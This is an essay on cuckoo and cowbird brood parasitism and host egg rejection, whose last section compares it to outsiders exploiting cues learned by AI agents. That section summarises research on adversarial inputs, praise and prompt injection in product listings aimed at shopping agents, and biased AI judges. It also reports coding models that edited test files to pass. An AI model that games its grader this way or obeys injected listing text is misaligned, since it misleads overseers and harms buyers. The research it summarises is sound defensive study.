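Learning to recognise eggs is much safer for a host than learning to recognise chicks, and a host that removes a foreign egg in time can save most of its clutch. Yet many hosts incubate eggs that look nothing like their own. Davies gives two examples from South Africa. The jacobin cuckoo lays a plain white egg among the spotted eggs of bulbuls, and the red-chested cuckoo lays a uniform brown egg in the nests of Cape robins, whose eggs are paler and spotted.

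Biologists have two main explanations. One is evolutionary lag, in which rejection would benefit the host but has not yet had time to evolve. The other is equilibrium, in which rejection would harm the host at least as much as it helps, so more time would make no difference.

### The coevolutionary cycle

In the cycle Davies describes, hosts at first accept any egg, and the parasite's egg does not match theirs. Parasitism then favours hosts that reject odd eggs, and their rejection favours parasites whose eggs look more like the host's. If hosts make many mistakes when judging good copies and parasites are scarce, hosts may do best to accept well-matched eggs, and the cycle stops there. Heavier parasitism favours hosts that discriminate more finely or lay eggs that are harder to copy. The parasite can also move to a host species that does not yet reject odd eggs, and the cycle starts again.

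Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Evolution of Host Defensive Behavior*, describe such a change of host in Nagano, a prefecture in central Japan. About 60 years earlier, the common cuckoo's main host there was the Siberian meadow bunting, which cuckoos now seldom use. They had since begun to parasitize the azure-winged magpie, which at first rejected no cuckoo eggs and suffered severe parasitism. Magpies rejected 35% of cuckoo eggs in Nagano city after about 15 years of contact, and 42% at Azumino after about 20 years.

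Cuckoos in the area had also begun to use great reed warblers. Lotem and colleagues thought the local cuckoo eggs were changing from dark lines on white, like the bunting's eggs, to dark spots on a pale background, like the warbler's. The warblers rejected 62% of these eggs, although observers had seen no cuckoos in the area 30 years before. Lotem and colleagues doubt that such a high rate could have evolved in that time. The warblers more probably kept the defence from an earlier period of parasitism, or interbred with birds from places where cuckoos were common.

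### Acceptors among cuckoo and cowbird hosts

Davies compared experiments in which researchers had put poorly matched eggs in the nests of 58 cuckoo host species in Europe and Africa and 51 cowbird host species in North and South America. He classed a species as an acceptor if it rejected fewer than about a quarter of the eggs and as a rejector if it rejected more than three quarters.

| Response to unmatched eggs | Cuckoo hosts | Cowbird hosts |
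|---|---|---|
| Acceptor | 15 (26%) | 27 (53%) |
| Intermediate | 17 (29%) | 5 (10%) |
| Rejector | 26 (45%) | 19 (37%) |

Cowbird hosts included significantly more acceptors than cuckoo hosts did, and significantly fewer species that fell between acceptors and rejecters. Cuckoo hosts in Europe and Africa did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did cowbird hosts in North and South America.

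The experiments used different model eggs, and nobody measured how closely each one matched the host's own eggs. A single average for each species also hides differences between populations. Still, 16 cuckoo hosts tested in both Britain and Norway had similar rejection rates in each, so much of the variation is probably between species.

### The case for evolutionary lag

Stephen Rothstein found in 1975 that cowbird host species in North America either accepted nearly all foreign eggs or rejected nearly all of them. He proposed that the accepting species lack the genes for rejection. A mutation for rejection would be so useful that it would soon spread through the whole species, so researchers would seldom find a species in which only some birds reject foreign eggs.

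Rejection should spread faster where parasitism is heavier, because rejectors then have a larger advantage over acceptors. For a rough calculation, suppose young birds inherit their parents' behaviour unchanged. If rejectors leave 20% more offspring than acceptors, they go from a quarter of the population to three quarters in about 12 generations. If they leave only 2% more, the same change takes about 110 generations. Cowbird hosts tend to suffer heavier parasitism than cuckoo hosts, according to Davies, which could explain why so few of them are at an intermediate stage.

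The recent spread of brown-headed cowbirds through North America could explain why so many of their hosts accept cowbird eggs. Shiny cowbirds have also met new hosts as they spread north from South America into the Caribbean, reaching the south-eastern United States only in the late twentieth century.

If lag is the explanation, hosts with a long history of parasitism should have better defences than new ones. Hosoi and Rothstein, cited by Davies, tested this by comparing grassland and scrub birds, which have long lived with brown-headed cowbirds, with forest birds that encountered cowbirds as farmland broke up the woods. The old hosts rejected more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for how many of its own young each species loses to a cowbird.

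Grassland and forest birds differ in other ways that might affect rejection. But Hosoi and Rothstein also found that among old hosts, the species that lose the most young to parasitism reject most strongly, while among new hosts rejection was unrelated to losses. Habitat alone would not obviously produce this difference, but it is expected under evolutionary lag, because only the old hosts have had time to adapt to their losses.

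As great spotted cuckoos went from parasitizing 40% of Spanish magpie nests to 60%, the magpies' rejection of eggs unlike their own rose by 28% in nine years. The magpies may have evolved, or individual magpies may have become stricter as the risk rose, as reed warblers do.

Inheritance alone may also not explain the rise in egg rejection among azure-winged magpies in Azumino, Japan. Suppose that 1% of them were rejectors at the start and that a generation lasts two years. For inheritance alone to raise the figure to 42% in 20 years, rejectors would have had to leave about 50% more offspring than acceptors in every generation. Cuckoos would have had to ruin about a third of the acceptors' nests to give rejectors that advantage. This is possible under severe parasitism, but learning may have contributed.

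The dunnock probably accepts cuckoo eggs because of evolutionary lag. The cuckoo's brown spotted egg should be easy to pick out among the dunnock's plain blue ones, so a dunnock that rejected it would seldom reject its own egg by mistake. Davies suggests a genetic test of lag across the common cuckoo's gentes. If hosts accept unmatched eggs because they are new hosts, the gentes that parasitize them should be the youngest.

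### How rejection can stop spreading

The model by Takasu and colleagues shows how acceptance could persist no matter how long a host has had to evolve rejection. It tracks both the number of cuckoos and the hosts' behaviour. In the model, a single gene determines whether a bird rejects foreign eggs, and a pair rejects them if either parent carries the rejection version of the gene.

Let *P* be the density of female cuckoos and *a* their efficiency at finding nests. If they search at random, a nest escapes them with probability e^(−*aP*). An accepting pair raises *f* daughters if its nest escapes and none if it does not. A rejecting pair raises ε*f* daughters in either case, where ε is a little less than 1 because rejection has costs such as mistakes. The expected numbers of daughters are therefore:

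- accepting pair: *f* × e^(−*aP*)
- rejecting pair: *f* × ε

Rejecting pairs do better when e^(−*aP*) is less than ε, that is, when cuckoos lay in more than 1 − ε of all nests. Takasu and colleagues had few data on how much rejection reduces breeding success and provisionally set ε at 0.95. At that value, rejecting pairs do better when cuckoos lay in more than 5% of nests.

Cuckoos can reproduce only in the nests of accepting pairs. If *H* is the density of female hosts, *A* the proportion of pairs that accept, *s* the annual survival of adult cuckoos and Γ the chance that an accepted egg produces a cuckoo that survives to breed, the density of cuckoos next year is:

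*sP* + Γ*HA*[1 − e^(−*aP*)]

Suppose nearly all hosts accept cuckoo eggs at first. Cuckoos then multiply until they lay in far more than 5% of nests, and rejectors leave more young than acceptors. As rejectors spread, fewer nests can produce a cuckoo, so the cuckoo population shrinks. Once cuckoos lay in only 5% of nests, rejectors no longer have an advantage and stop spreading. If rejectors became even more common, cuckoos would decline further and acceptors would leave more young than rejectors.

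In the simulation, the share of host pairs that reject cuckoo eggs rose to about 60% and stayed there. The equations give a balance with one female cuckoo for every 180 female hosts. Cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, but hosts accept the egg in only about 2% of all nests.

Whether rejection spreads depends on how many nests a female cuckoo can parasitise in a season while cuckoos are still rare. With the values used in the simulation, cuckoos die out if that number is below 3.3. Between 3.3 and 4.1, cuckoos persist but never become common enough for rejection to benefit hosts, so every host keeps accepting. Above 4.1, the proportion of accepting pairs settles at 4.1 divided by the number of nests. In the simulation the number was 11.2, which gives 37%. Doubling the number would halve the proportion, but no increase could bring it to zero.

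Takasu and colleagues point out that a host without defences is therefore not necessarily a new one. But the range in which all hosts accept is narrow when rejection reduces a brood by 5%, and would stretch from 3.3 to 12.4 nests if the reduction were 20%. Losses that high are plausible when the cuckoo's egg is a good copy, but less so when it looks nothing like the host's, so the model explains mixed responses better than it explains species such as the dunnock.

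The model also treats every bird as either a rejector or an acceptor for life, whereas nearly all the great reed warblers in Japan could reject. Lotem and colleagues suggest a different equilibrium, in which some cuckoo eggs survive because young females are still learning what their own eggs look like. This would keep rejection below 100% even if every bird had the same genes.

### One parasite with many hosts

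A cowbird that uses many species does not depend on any one of them, so its numbers may stay high after some hosts have begun to reject eggs. Takasu (1999), in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*, extended the model to this case. In the extended model, each host has its own break-even density of parasites, above which rejection benefits the host, and the parasites use all the hosts without preference.

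Suppose three hosts have break-even densities of 2, 5 and 10 cowbirds per square kilometre, and the cowbird density is 12 while all three accept. Rejection begins to spread in every host, and the density falls. Once it drops below 10, rejection is no longer advantageous for the third host, which returns to accepting. The other two continue to evolve rejection. If the density levels off at 5, the first host ends up rejecting every time, the second stays mixed and the third accepts every time. In the general model, at most one host is mixed at equilibrium, however many hosts there are.

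The third host loses little by accepting cowbird eggs because the other hosts' defences keep cowbirds scarce. It could go on accepting them indefinitely, even if it had the genes for rejection.

Lag and Takasu's equilibrium thus both predict that cowbird hosts will fall into two groups with few species in between, so this split does not distinguish between them. Hosoi and Rothstein's comparison does, because in the equilibrium model a host's behaviour depends on its costs and not on how long it has been exposed to cowbirds. Rothstein also calculated that, at current rates of parasitism, many acceptors would gain by rejecting, which would not be true at equilibrium. Lag therefore looks like the better explanation for many cowbird hosts, unless the calculations omit an important cost of rejection.

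### Hosts that gain little by rejecting

A host with a small bill may be unable to pierce the cowbird's thick eggshell or lift the egg out, and then it can only abandon the nest or accept the egg. Accepting is better if the host can expect to raise more of its own young alongside the cowbird than in a new nest. That is more likely where nest sites are scarce or food becomes harder to find later in the season.

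Even hosts that can remove a foreign egg may harm their own clutch in the process. Baltimore orioles often damage their own eggs while rejecting a cowbird's, according to Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022) in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*.

In Australia, a long breeding season may make parasitism less harmful. Lesley and Michael Brooker studied splendid fairy-wrens, which always accept cuckoo eggs and can breed over about five months. Young fairy-wrens stay on their parents' territory until at least the following year, and the territory can hold only so many, so a pair that raises a first brood is less likely to breed again that season. A pair that loses its first brood to a cuckoo still has time to catch up. Davies accepts that this makes a cuckoo less harmful but asks why the wrens do not reject the egg anyway and save themselves the work.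 The long season can explain why selection for rejection is weak, but accepting the egg would be better than rejecting it only if rejection also had a disadvantage.

### Nest destruction by parasites

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi suggested that hosts may accept parasites' eggs because the parasites destroy the broods of hosts that reject them. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. It requires the parasite to return to a nest where it has laid and attack if its egg or chick is gone.

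Retaliation by the parasite can favour acceptance only if hosts that accept can still raise some of their own young, as magpies can with great spotted cuckoos and most cowbird hosts can. It cannot favour acceptance in hosts of the common cuckoo, which lose their own brood if they accept the egg.

Manuel Soler and colleagues tested the idea in 1995 by removing great spotted cuckoo eggs from magpie nests. These nests suffered more predation than control nests. In the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, Soler says most of the experimental nests were preyed on, which surprised his team because they had never seen cuckoos attack nests. Other researchers found no such retaliation by great spotted cuckoos in Israel or common cuckoos in Japan. The result from Japan fits the theory, but the one from Israel suggests that great spotted cuckoos do not retaliate everywhere.

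*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) reports a larger experiment with brown-headed cowbirds and prothonotary warblers in southern Illinois. The warblers nest in holes and accept cowbird eggs. In earlier years, more than 95% of nests in boxes on greased poles had succeeded, because ordinary predators could not climb the poles. When the researchers removed cowbird eggs from 50 such nests in 2002, only 60% succeeded.

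Over the next four years, they varied whether they removed eggs and whether cowbirds could get into the nests. Cowbirds could fit through a 44-millimetre entrance, but only the warblers could fit through a 32-millimetre one. The table gives the results for 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair.

| Cowbird egg | Cowbird access | Nests | Nests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Open throughout | 46 | 56% |
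| None laid | Open throughout | 72 | 20% |
| Left in the nest | Open throughout | 32 | 6% |
| Removed | Closed after removal | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Closed from the start | 16 | 0% |

Nobody saw cowbirds destroy these nests, but the evidence against them is strong. The researchers removed eggs in the same way from 16 nests that they then closed to cowbirds, and none of those nests failed, so the researchers' interference does not explain the losses. None of another 17 unparasitised nests failed either, although cowbirds could have entered them. Warblers had started those nests late in the season, after cowbirds had stopped laying.

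The losses at nests where no cowbird had laid point to a motive other than retaliation. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to use it can destroy the eggs, which makes the host lay again and gives the cowbird another chance to add its own egg. Biologists call this farming. Unlike retaliation, it doesn't depend on the host having rejected a cowbird egg.

Hoover and Robinson conclude that the cowbirds both farm and retaliate, because cowbirds that only farmed should have destroyed equal proportions of the unparasitised nests and those that had lost a cowbird egg, rather than 20% and 56%. But a cowbird had certainly found every nest from which the researchers took an egg, whereas cowbirds may have missed some of the unparasitised nests. If cowbirds destroy any nest they know about that has no cowbird egg in it, farming could explain much of the difference.

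The reason may not matter much to the warbler. If 44% of nests survive after the cowbird egg is removed and 94% survive when it stays, a warbler that expects no further nest does better to accept the egg as long as raising a cowbird leaves it at least 47% of its normal brood (0.44 divided by 0.94). In the experiment, nests that lost the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer warbler young than nests that kept it. The researchers did not measure output over the whole season, and a second nest could make up some of the loss. But cowbirds parasitised 17 of the 20 replacement nests the team could check (85%), compared with 36% of other nests started in the same period.

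This high rate also suggests how a cowbird benefits from destroying a nest. An early objection to Zahavi's idea was that retaliation takes effort and does nothing for an egg that is already lost. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014) addresses this objection with a model in which hosts change their behaviour after an attack. Retaliation can then benefit the parasite if the host accepts the next egg and the same parasite laid it. At least six to eight cowbirds used the Illinois site, and any of them could have laid in a replacement nest, so the female that destroyed the first nest may not always have benefited.

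A later paper, *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (2016), describes simulations in which behaviour cycles. Retaliation spreads when many hosts reject parasitic eggs, but when few do, a parasite rarely has anything to retaliate against.

It is unclear how often cowbirds retaliate in the wild. Prothonotary warblers in nest boxes are probably unusually easy for cowbirds to find and watch. Turner and colleagues looked for the same effect in records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia from 1990 to 2012. Researchers there had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests with eggs removed were more likely to fledge young, the opposite of what would be expected if cowbirds retaliated, and did about as well as 1,539 unparasitised nests.

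The juncos had little to gain by accepting in any case, because only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg fledged any juncos. The researchers had not removed eggs at random, and ordinary predators could reach the nests, so a few acts of retaliation might have gone undetected. In notes from six nests, observers blamed cowbirds for killing nestlings or damaging eggs, or suspected them of it. Some of these nests had never held a cowbird egg, which fits farming better than retaliation.

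Some hosts, including American robins and gray catbirds, regularly eject cowbird eggs and still breed successfully, which they should not be able to do if cowbirds commonly retaliated everywhere. Programmes that remove cowbirds also have not consistently reduced nest predation, according to Hoover and Robinson. Retaliation could help keep prothonotary warblers from evolving rejection, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 27 acceptors in Davies's survey.

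### Differences between populations

Hosts that face more cuckoos generally reject more eggs, but recent studies have found exceptions. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* (2024) compared magpie-robins, which cuckoos parasitise heavily, with shamas, which they parasitise less. Magpie-robins rejected about half of the eggs unlike their own, whether the researchers placed them inside or outside the nest cup. Shamas rejected 23% of the eggs inside and 13% of those outside, and rolled another 13% of the outside eggs into the nest. Magpie-robins rejected more, as expected, but a comparison of two species cannot rule out other causes.

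In *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) expected a similar pattern within one species, with less egg rejection where there were no parasites. At a site in Wuhan, Asian koels, which are large parasitic cuckoos, had laid in 10 of 242 magpie nests. The researchers found no parasitism at two other sites, one in the north-east and one on the edge of the Tibetan Plateau. They put red or blue model eggs in 114 nests across the three sites, and magpies at all three rejected close to 100% of them.

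However, the Wuhan magpies accepted every koel egg. Koel eggs look much like the magpies' own, at least to people, so a bird can be excellent at rejecting odd eggs and still raise parasites. Red and blue eggs may have been too easy to recognise to reveal any difference between the populations, and closer copies of the magpies' eggs might reveal one.

The magpies at the two unparasitised sites may have inherited their defence from ancestors that needed it. Those on the plateau spread there from lower altitudes in recent decades. The north-eastern site is 320 kilometres from a place where Indian cuckoos parasitise magpies, and people often hear Indian cuckoos near the site, so magpies there may still be at some risk. Azure-winged magpies in South Korea also strongly reject foreign eggs, although nobody has recorded parasitism of the species there. The Japanese magpies, which rejected no cuckoo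 eggs when cuckoos first parasitised them, evidently had a different history.

Great tits show a clearer difference between regions. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which European great tits rejected few foreign eggs, while those in China rejected 100% in the south and 52% in the north. The common cuckoo is probably too big to lay in a great tit's nest hole, but China has smaller cuckoos that might be able to.

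House sparrows show the reverse, with strong rejection in Europe and none in Asia. The number of cuckoo species cannot explain both patterns. Crowded nesting may also favour egg recognition, partly because other females of the same species can lay in a nest. This could matter more for sparrows than cuckoos do.

### Defences that outlast parasitism

Song thrushes, blackbirds, chaffinches and Bohemian waxwings all have populations that reject foreign eggs at very high rates despite no current risk of parasitism. Other hosts stop rejecting them when parasites disappear, and this sometimes takes only a few years because individual birds adjust their behavior.

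Rejection persists in populations that no longer need it, which suggests that it can do very little harm to a bird whose own eggs look alike and whose nest contains no foreign ones. If rejectors left 0.1% fewer young than acceptors, they would take about 9,000 generations to fall from 99% of a population to 1%, by the same calculation as before. If they left just as many young, only chance would change their share of the population.

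Hosts lose their defences slowly, so a parasite that returns to a former host may still have its eggs rejected, even if the last cuckoo left long ago. New hosts are therefore easier to exploit than old ones, until a parasite has used most of the suitable species in its range.

### Specialisation and new species

Once several host species reject unmatched eggs, a female cuckoo can succeed only with hosts whose eggs resemble hers. Davies argues that this pushes parasites to specialise, either as separate gentes or as separate species.

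Scott Lanyon found in 1992 that the most specialised cowbirds were the oldest species in the cowbird family tree and the two with the most hosts were the youngest. He concluded that specialists evolve into generalists. Davies argues that young species may instead start with many hosts and narrow their choice as those hosts evolve defences, so the older species have had more time to specialise. The number of hosts can also change too quickly for living species to be a good guide to how many their ancestors had.

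Common cuckoos of different gentes can interbreed without spoiling their egg mimicry, so specialisation does not always split a species. In Australian bronze-cuckoos, however, interbreeding could spoil the mimicry of host chicks. Young with parents from two different lines might resemble neither host's chicks, and both hosts might throw them out. Cuckoos that mated within their own line would then leave more surviving offspring, and the lines would diverge.

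Rejection by hosts would explain the genetic divergence that *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation* (2024) found between bronze-cuckoos with different hosts. Distance can also make populations diverge, but some of these cuckoos live side by side, so their divergence is good evidence that rejection by hosts can help split one parasite species into two.

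## How outside parties exploit learned cues in AI systems

An outsider can exploit an AI system much as a cuckoo exploits a reed warbler, provided the system has learned to rely on cues that the outsider can fake. Developers train most current systems by running a model on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs score better. The model learns to respond to features that went with good outcomes in those examples. If detailed, confident descriptions usually belonged to good products, the model may come to favour detail and confidence. These features are proxies, as loud begging is for a warbler, and a third party can fake them by writing a detailed, confident description of a poor product. Researchers call an input adversarial if someone builds or chooses it to make an AI system respond wrongly in a way that serves that person.

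With an adversarial input, the model is in the host's position. A different problem is that a model can exploit the process that trains it, which puts the model in the cuckoo's position. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding models that learned to pass tests by editing the test files instead of solving the problems. The host in this case is the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work.

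### Adversarial images and evolved patterns

Adversarial inputs first became known through image recognition. Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, give examples: a panda that a network labelled a gibbon, a handwritten 3 read as a 7, and altered road signs and medical scans. The changes can be too slight for a person to care about. They work because a picture has many pixels, and small changes to all of them can push the network's score in the same direction. If each of 784 pixels shifts the score by 0.01, the total shift is 7.84. An altered picture that fools one network often fools others too.

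Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, asked whether an animal's markings could evolve to deceive another animal's visual system in this way. They imagined a contest in which two birds judge each other's size and the smaller one retreats. They trained a neural network, as a stand-in for the bird's visual system, to estimate the height of a model bird pasted into 40,000 pictures of natural scenes at different sizes, angles and brightnesses. They then altered the colours of a small, a medium and a large bird, step by step, in whatever direction raised the network's estimate.

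The network's size estimates for all three birds rose considerably, although the birds' real size never changed. Their edges grew stronger, their centres faded, and they took on colours that were absent from the training data, so the network had not been trained to judge them correctly. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that the bright colours of some guppies may work partly in this way, which would make them supernormal stimuli.

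Patterns developed against one network also fooled four others trained separately. The patterns did not fool a network with very little training, so the weakness came from something the trained networks had all learned.

The large bird still looked largest, perhaps because it had more surface to alter, so the network could still identify it. That would not help a host bird, which has to decide whether an egg is its own, not which of several cheats is biggest. The network also stayed fixed while the birds changed, whereas real receivers can evolve. The simulation shows that deceptive patterns exist, but not that natural selection would find them, because the researchers calculated the most useful change at each step, while evolution has to work with random variants.

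Rademaker and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model of the immune system. A T cell must respond to foreign molecules and ignore the body's own, and it tells them apart largely by how long they stay bound to its receptors. Suppose a cell meets *L* foreign molecules that bind for a time τ, and *L*ₐ others that bind for a shorter time τₐ. In one version of the model, the cell's response is proportional to:

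(*L*τ⁴ + *L*ₐτₐ⁴) / (*L*τ² + *L*ₐτₐ²)

When only foreign molecules are present, *L* cancels out and the response is τ², so it depends on binding time but not on quantity. In an invented example, foreign molecules bind for 10 seconds and the cell reacts to any response above 64. Alone, they produce a response of 100. If each foreign molecule is accompanied by ten others that bind for 3 seconds, the response falls to 57 and the cell does not react.

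This is a false acceptance without mimicry. Many weak binders mask the foreign molecules, which are themselves as recognisable as before. Rademaker and colleagues show that the weak binders correspond mathematically to the slightly altered pixels of an adversarial image. Some researchers have proposed that HIV exploits this effect to escape T cells.

### Rewording a listing

People increasingly use AI agents, language models that can take actions such as browsing a shop or calling another program. An agent that chooses among options resembles a host inspecting a clutch, and sellers have a reason to design options it will pick.

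Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure how AI agents choose products. The shop displayed eight products in two rows, and the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often if it appeared in the middle of the top row as it would if the product were in the bottom right corner.

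The researchers then had another AI rewrite one product's description to attract the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the new description made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, and added between 9 and 24 points in the rest. Some of these gains may have come from clearer information, since the rewriter was told to stay truthful.

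Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested the effects of praise and information separately. In each trial, a model received one request and chose between two tools that could serve it, such as two weather services, whose descriptions differed in one respect. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data. Adding four kinds of praise, none of which made a checkable claim, raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative such as "world-class" raised it about as much as a real specification did.

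Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. When the weaker tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300-megabyte file, where one tool had a limit of 5 megabytes and the other 2 gigabytes. Nano chose the inadequate tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. But when the weaker tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, however much it was praised. Distinct egg types similarly help zitting cisticolas recognize parasitic eggs.

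Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and the figures for mini come from only two kinds of task. The main results are provisional until independent raters have checked the praise phrases. An earlier exploratory study with less tightly controlled sales text found an effect in the same direction in all five models it compared, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected.

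The order of the listings could matter even more than praise. When the two descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was 72 percentage points higher than the second's for both small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite tendency, choosing the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

### How much a cue is worth

A choice rate cannot rise above 100%, so it may hide differences between strong cues. The same problem arose with azure-winged magpies, which rejected nearly all red and blue model eggs at every site. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoided this problem by raising the price of the product with the cue until the AI chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point measures how much the cue was worth.

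Researchers offered GPT-4o, a 2024 model, pairs of headphones that matched in price, rating and specifications. The table shows the results of adding one sentence to a listing. In the last row, the rival listing stated the same fact in negative form.

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Extra price it offset |
|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
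| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the neutral sentence seemed to influence choices as much as the best-seller claim, but it offset less than a sixth as large a price increase. The scarcity claim won more choices than the positive framing at equal prices, but it offset only a small price increase, less than the positive framing did.

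These figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. If a cue adds *b* to the log-odds of choosing a product, and each percentage point of extra price subtracts *s*, the cue offsets an extra price of *b*/*s* percentage points. For a model half as sensitive to price, the same cue would offset twice as much. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but price also had little effect on its choices when no cue was present.

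A preference for best-sellers can be reasonable, because the claim is useful information if it is true. GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant endorsements. An endorsement from "audio experts" offset only 1.9% of the price of a coffee machine, while one from relevant experts offset about 22%. The effect of positive framing is better evidence of a weakness that sellers could exploit, since both listings stated the same fact. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products in each category, and rewording the task moved the strongest results by up to about 8 points, so the ranking of the cues is more reliable than the exact percentages.

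### AI sellers and AI buyers

In these experiments, researchers chose the cues or asked for a single rewrite. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, let AI sellers revise their descriptions over many rounds, which is closer to how parasites adapt to hosts. Their market offered ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon and ten for Instagram. The researchers first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and checked for 12 kinds of information, such as price or follower count, so they knew in advance which tools could answer each of the 360 possible questions.

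The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only a short description of each tool, in random order. The sellers saw a sample of what their own tool returned, every rival's description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Their only goal was to get chosen more often, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade exaggeration. In each market, all ten sellers ran on the same model, and they rewrote their descriptions before each of 19 rounds.

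With all five seller models, the tool descriptions came to list more kinds of information, including some that the tools usually failed to return. The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool, averaged over the two buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
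| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

The averages can hide large differences between agents. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the seller on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's.

A seller's gain did not always harm the buyer. Under four of the seller models, the best tool mostly lost business to other capable tools, and buyers still got answers about as often as before. Some buyers did slightly better because fuller descriptions helped them pick the right tool for each question.

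Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. By the end, its Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 under the other models. Its sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions were nearly alike. The buyers then relied on list position, taking the first tool 61% to 79% of the time. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%.

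Copying can make a cue useless. Suppose three tools in ten return a certain kind of information and only those three claim to. A buyer that trusts the claim is always right. If the other seven copy the claim, the buyer is right 30% of the time, the same as if it ignored the descriptions. Similarly, however strict its threshold, a host cannot tell its own eggs from a parasite's by a feature that is equally common in both.

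The buyers saw no prices, vendor names or user numbers. They also started each question with no memory of earlier failures, whereas real buyers could learn which sellers to avoid. Each market used only one seller model, so the experiment cannot show whether one dishonest seller would push honest ones to exaggerate.

### Instructions disguised as information

A seller can also try prompt injection on the buyer's AI. Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, written so that the system follows it as an instruction. The exploited cue is the text's instruction-like form. During training, text in this form presumably came mostly from people entitled to give instructions, but anyone who can write a product listing can imitate it.

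*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt injection with ordinary manipulation in a simulated market. AI agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, and some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals or injected instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful injections. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the attackers did not adapt after failed attempts, so the results are a poor guide to how often injections succeed against current systems.

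Even the models that resisted manipulation could be exploited without deceptive text. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received (60% to 100% of cases) and almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal.

### AI judges and a taste for AI text

Developers also use language models as judges to score answers or choose the better of two. *BiasScope* (2026) reports that one small judge, Mistral-7B, favoured answers for their length, for dramatic or attractive wording, and for information irrelevant to the task. A writer can add all of these without improving the answer.

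Labels can also sway AI judges. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models chose between a literary passage by a person and one by an AI. Without labels, they chose the AI's passage 49.5% of the time. When a label correctly credited it to "an award-winning AI", the figure fell to 41.0%, and when the labels were swapped, it rose to 60.6%. The text was the same each time, so anyone able to swap correct labels could have raised the AI passage's share by almost 20 percentage points.

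Those judges showed no preference for AI writing when they did not know who had written it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a strong preference for AI writing in other kinds of text. They gave five language models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Human assistants chose between the same descriptions without knowing who had written them, as a rough check on whether the AI's descriptions were simply better.

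| Item and AI writer | AI models chose the AI's text | People chose the AI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference was largest for products, where most people preferred the human-written description and the models more often chose the AI-written one. Only 13 human assistants took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are approximate. The models are also several generations old.

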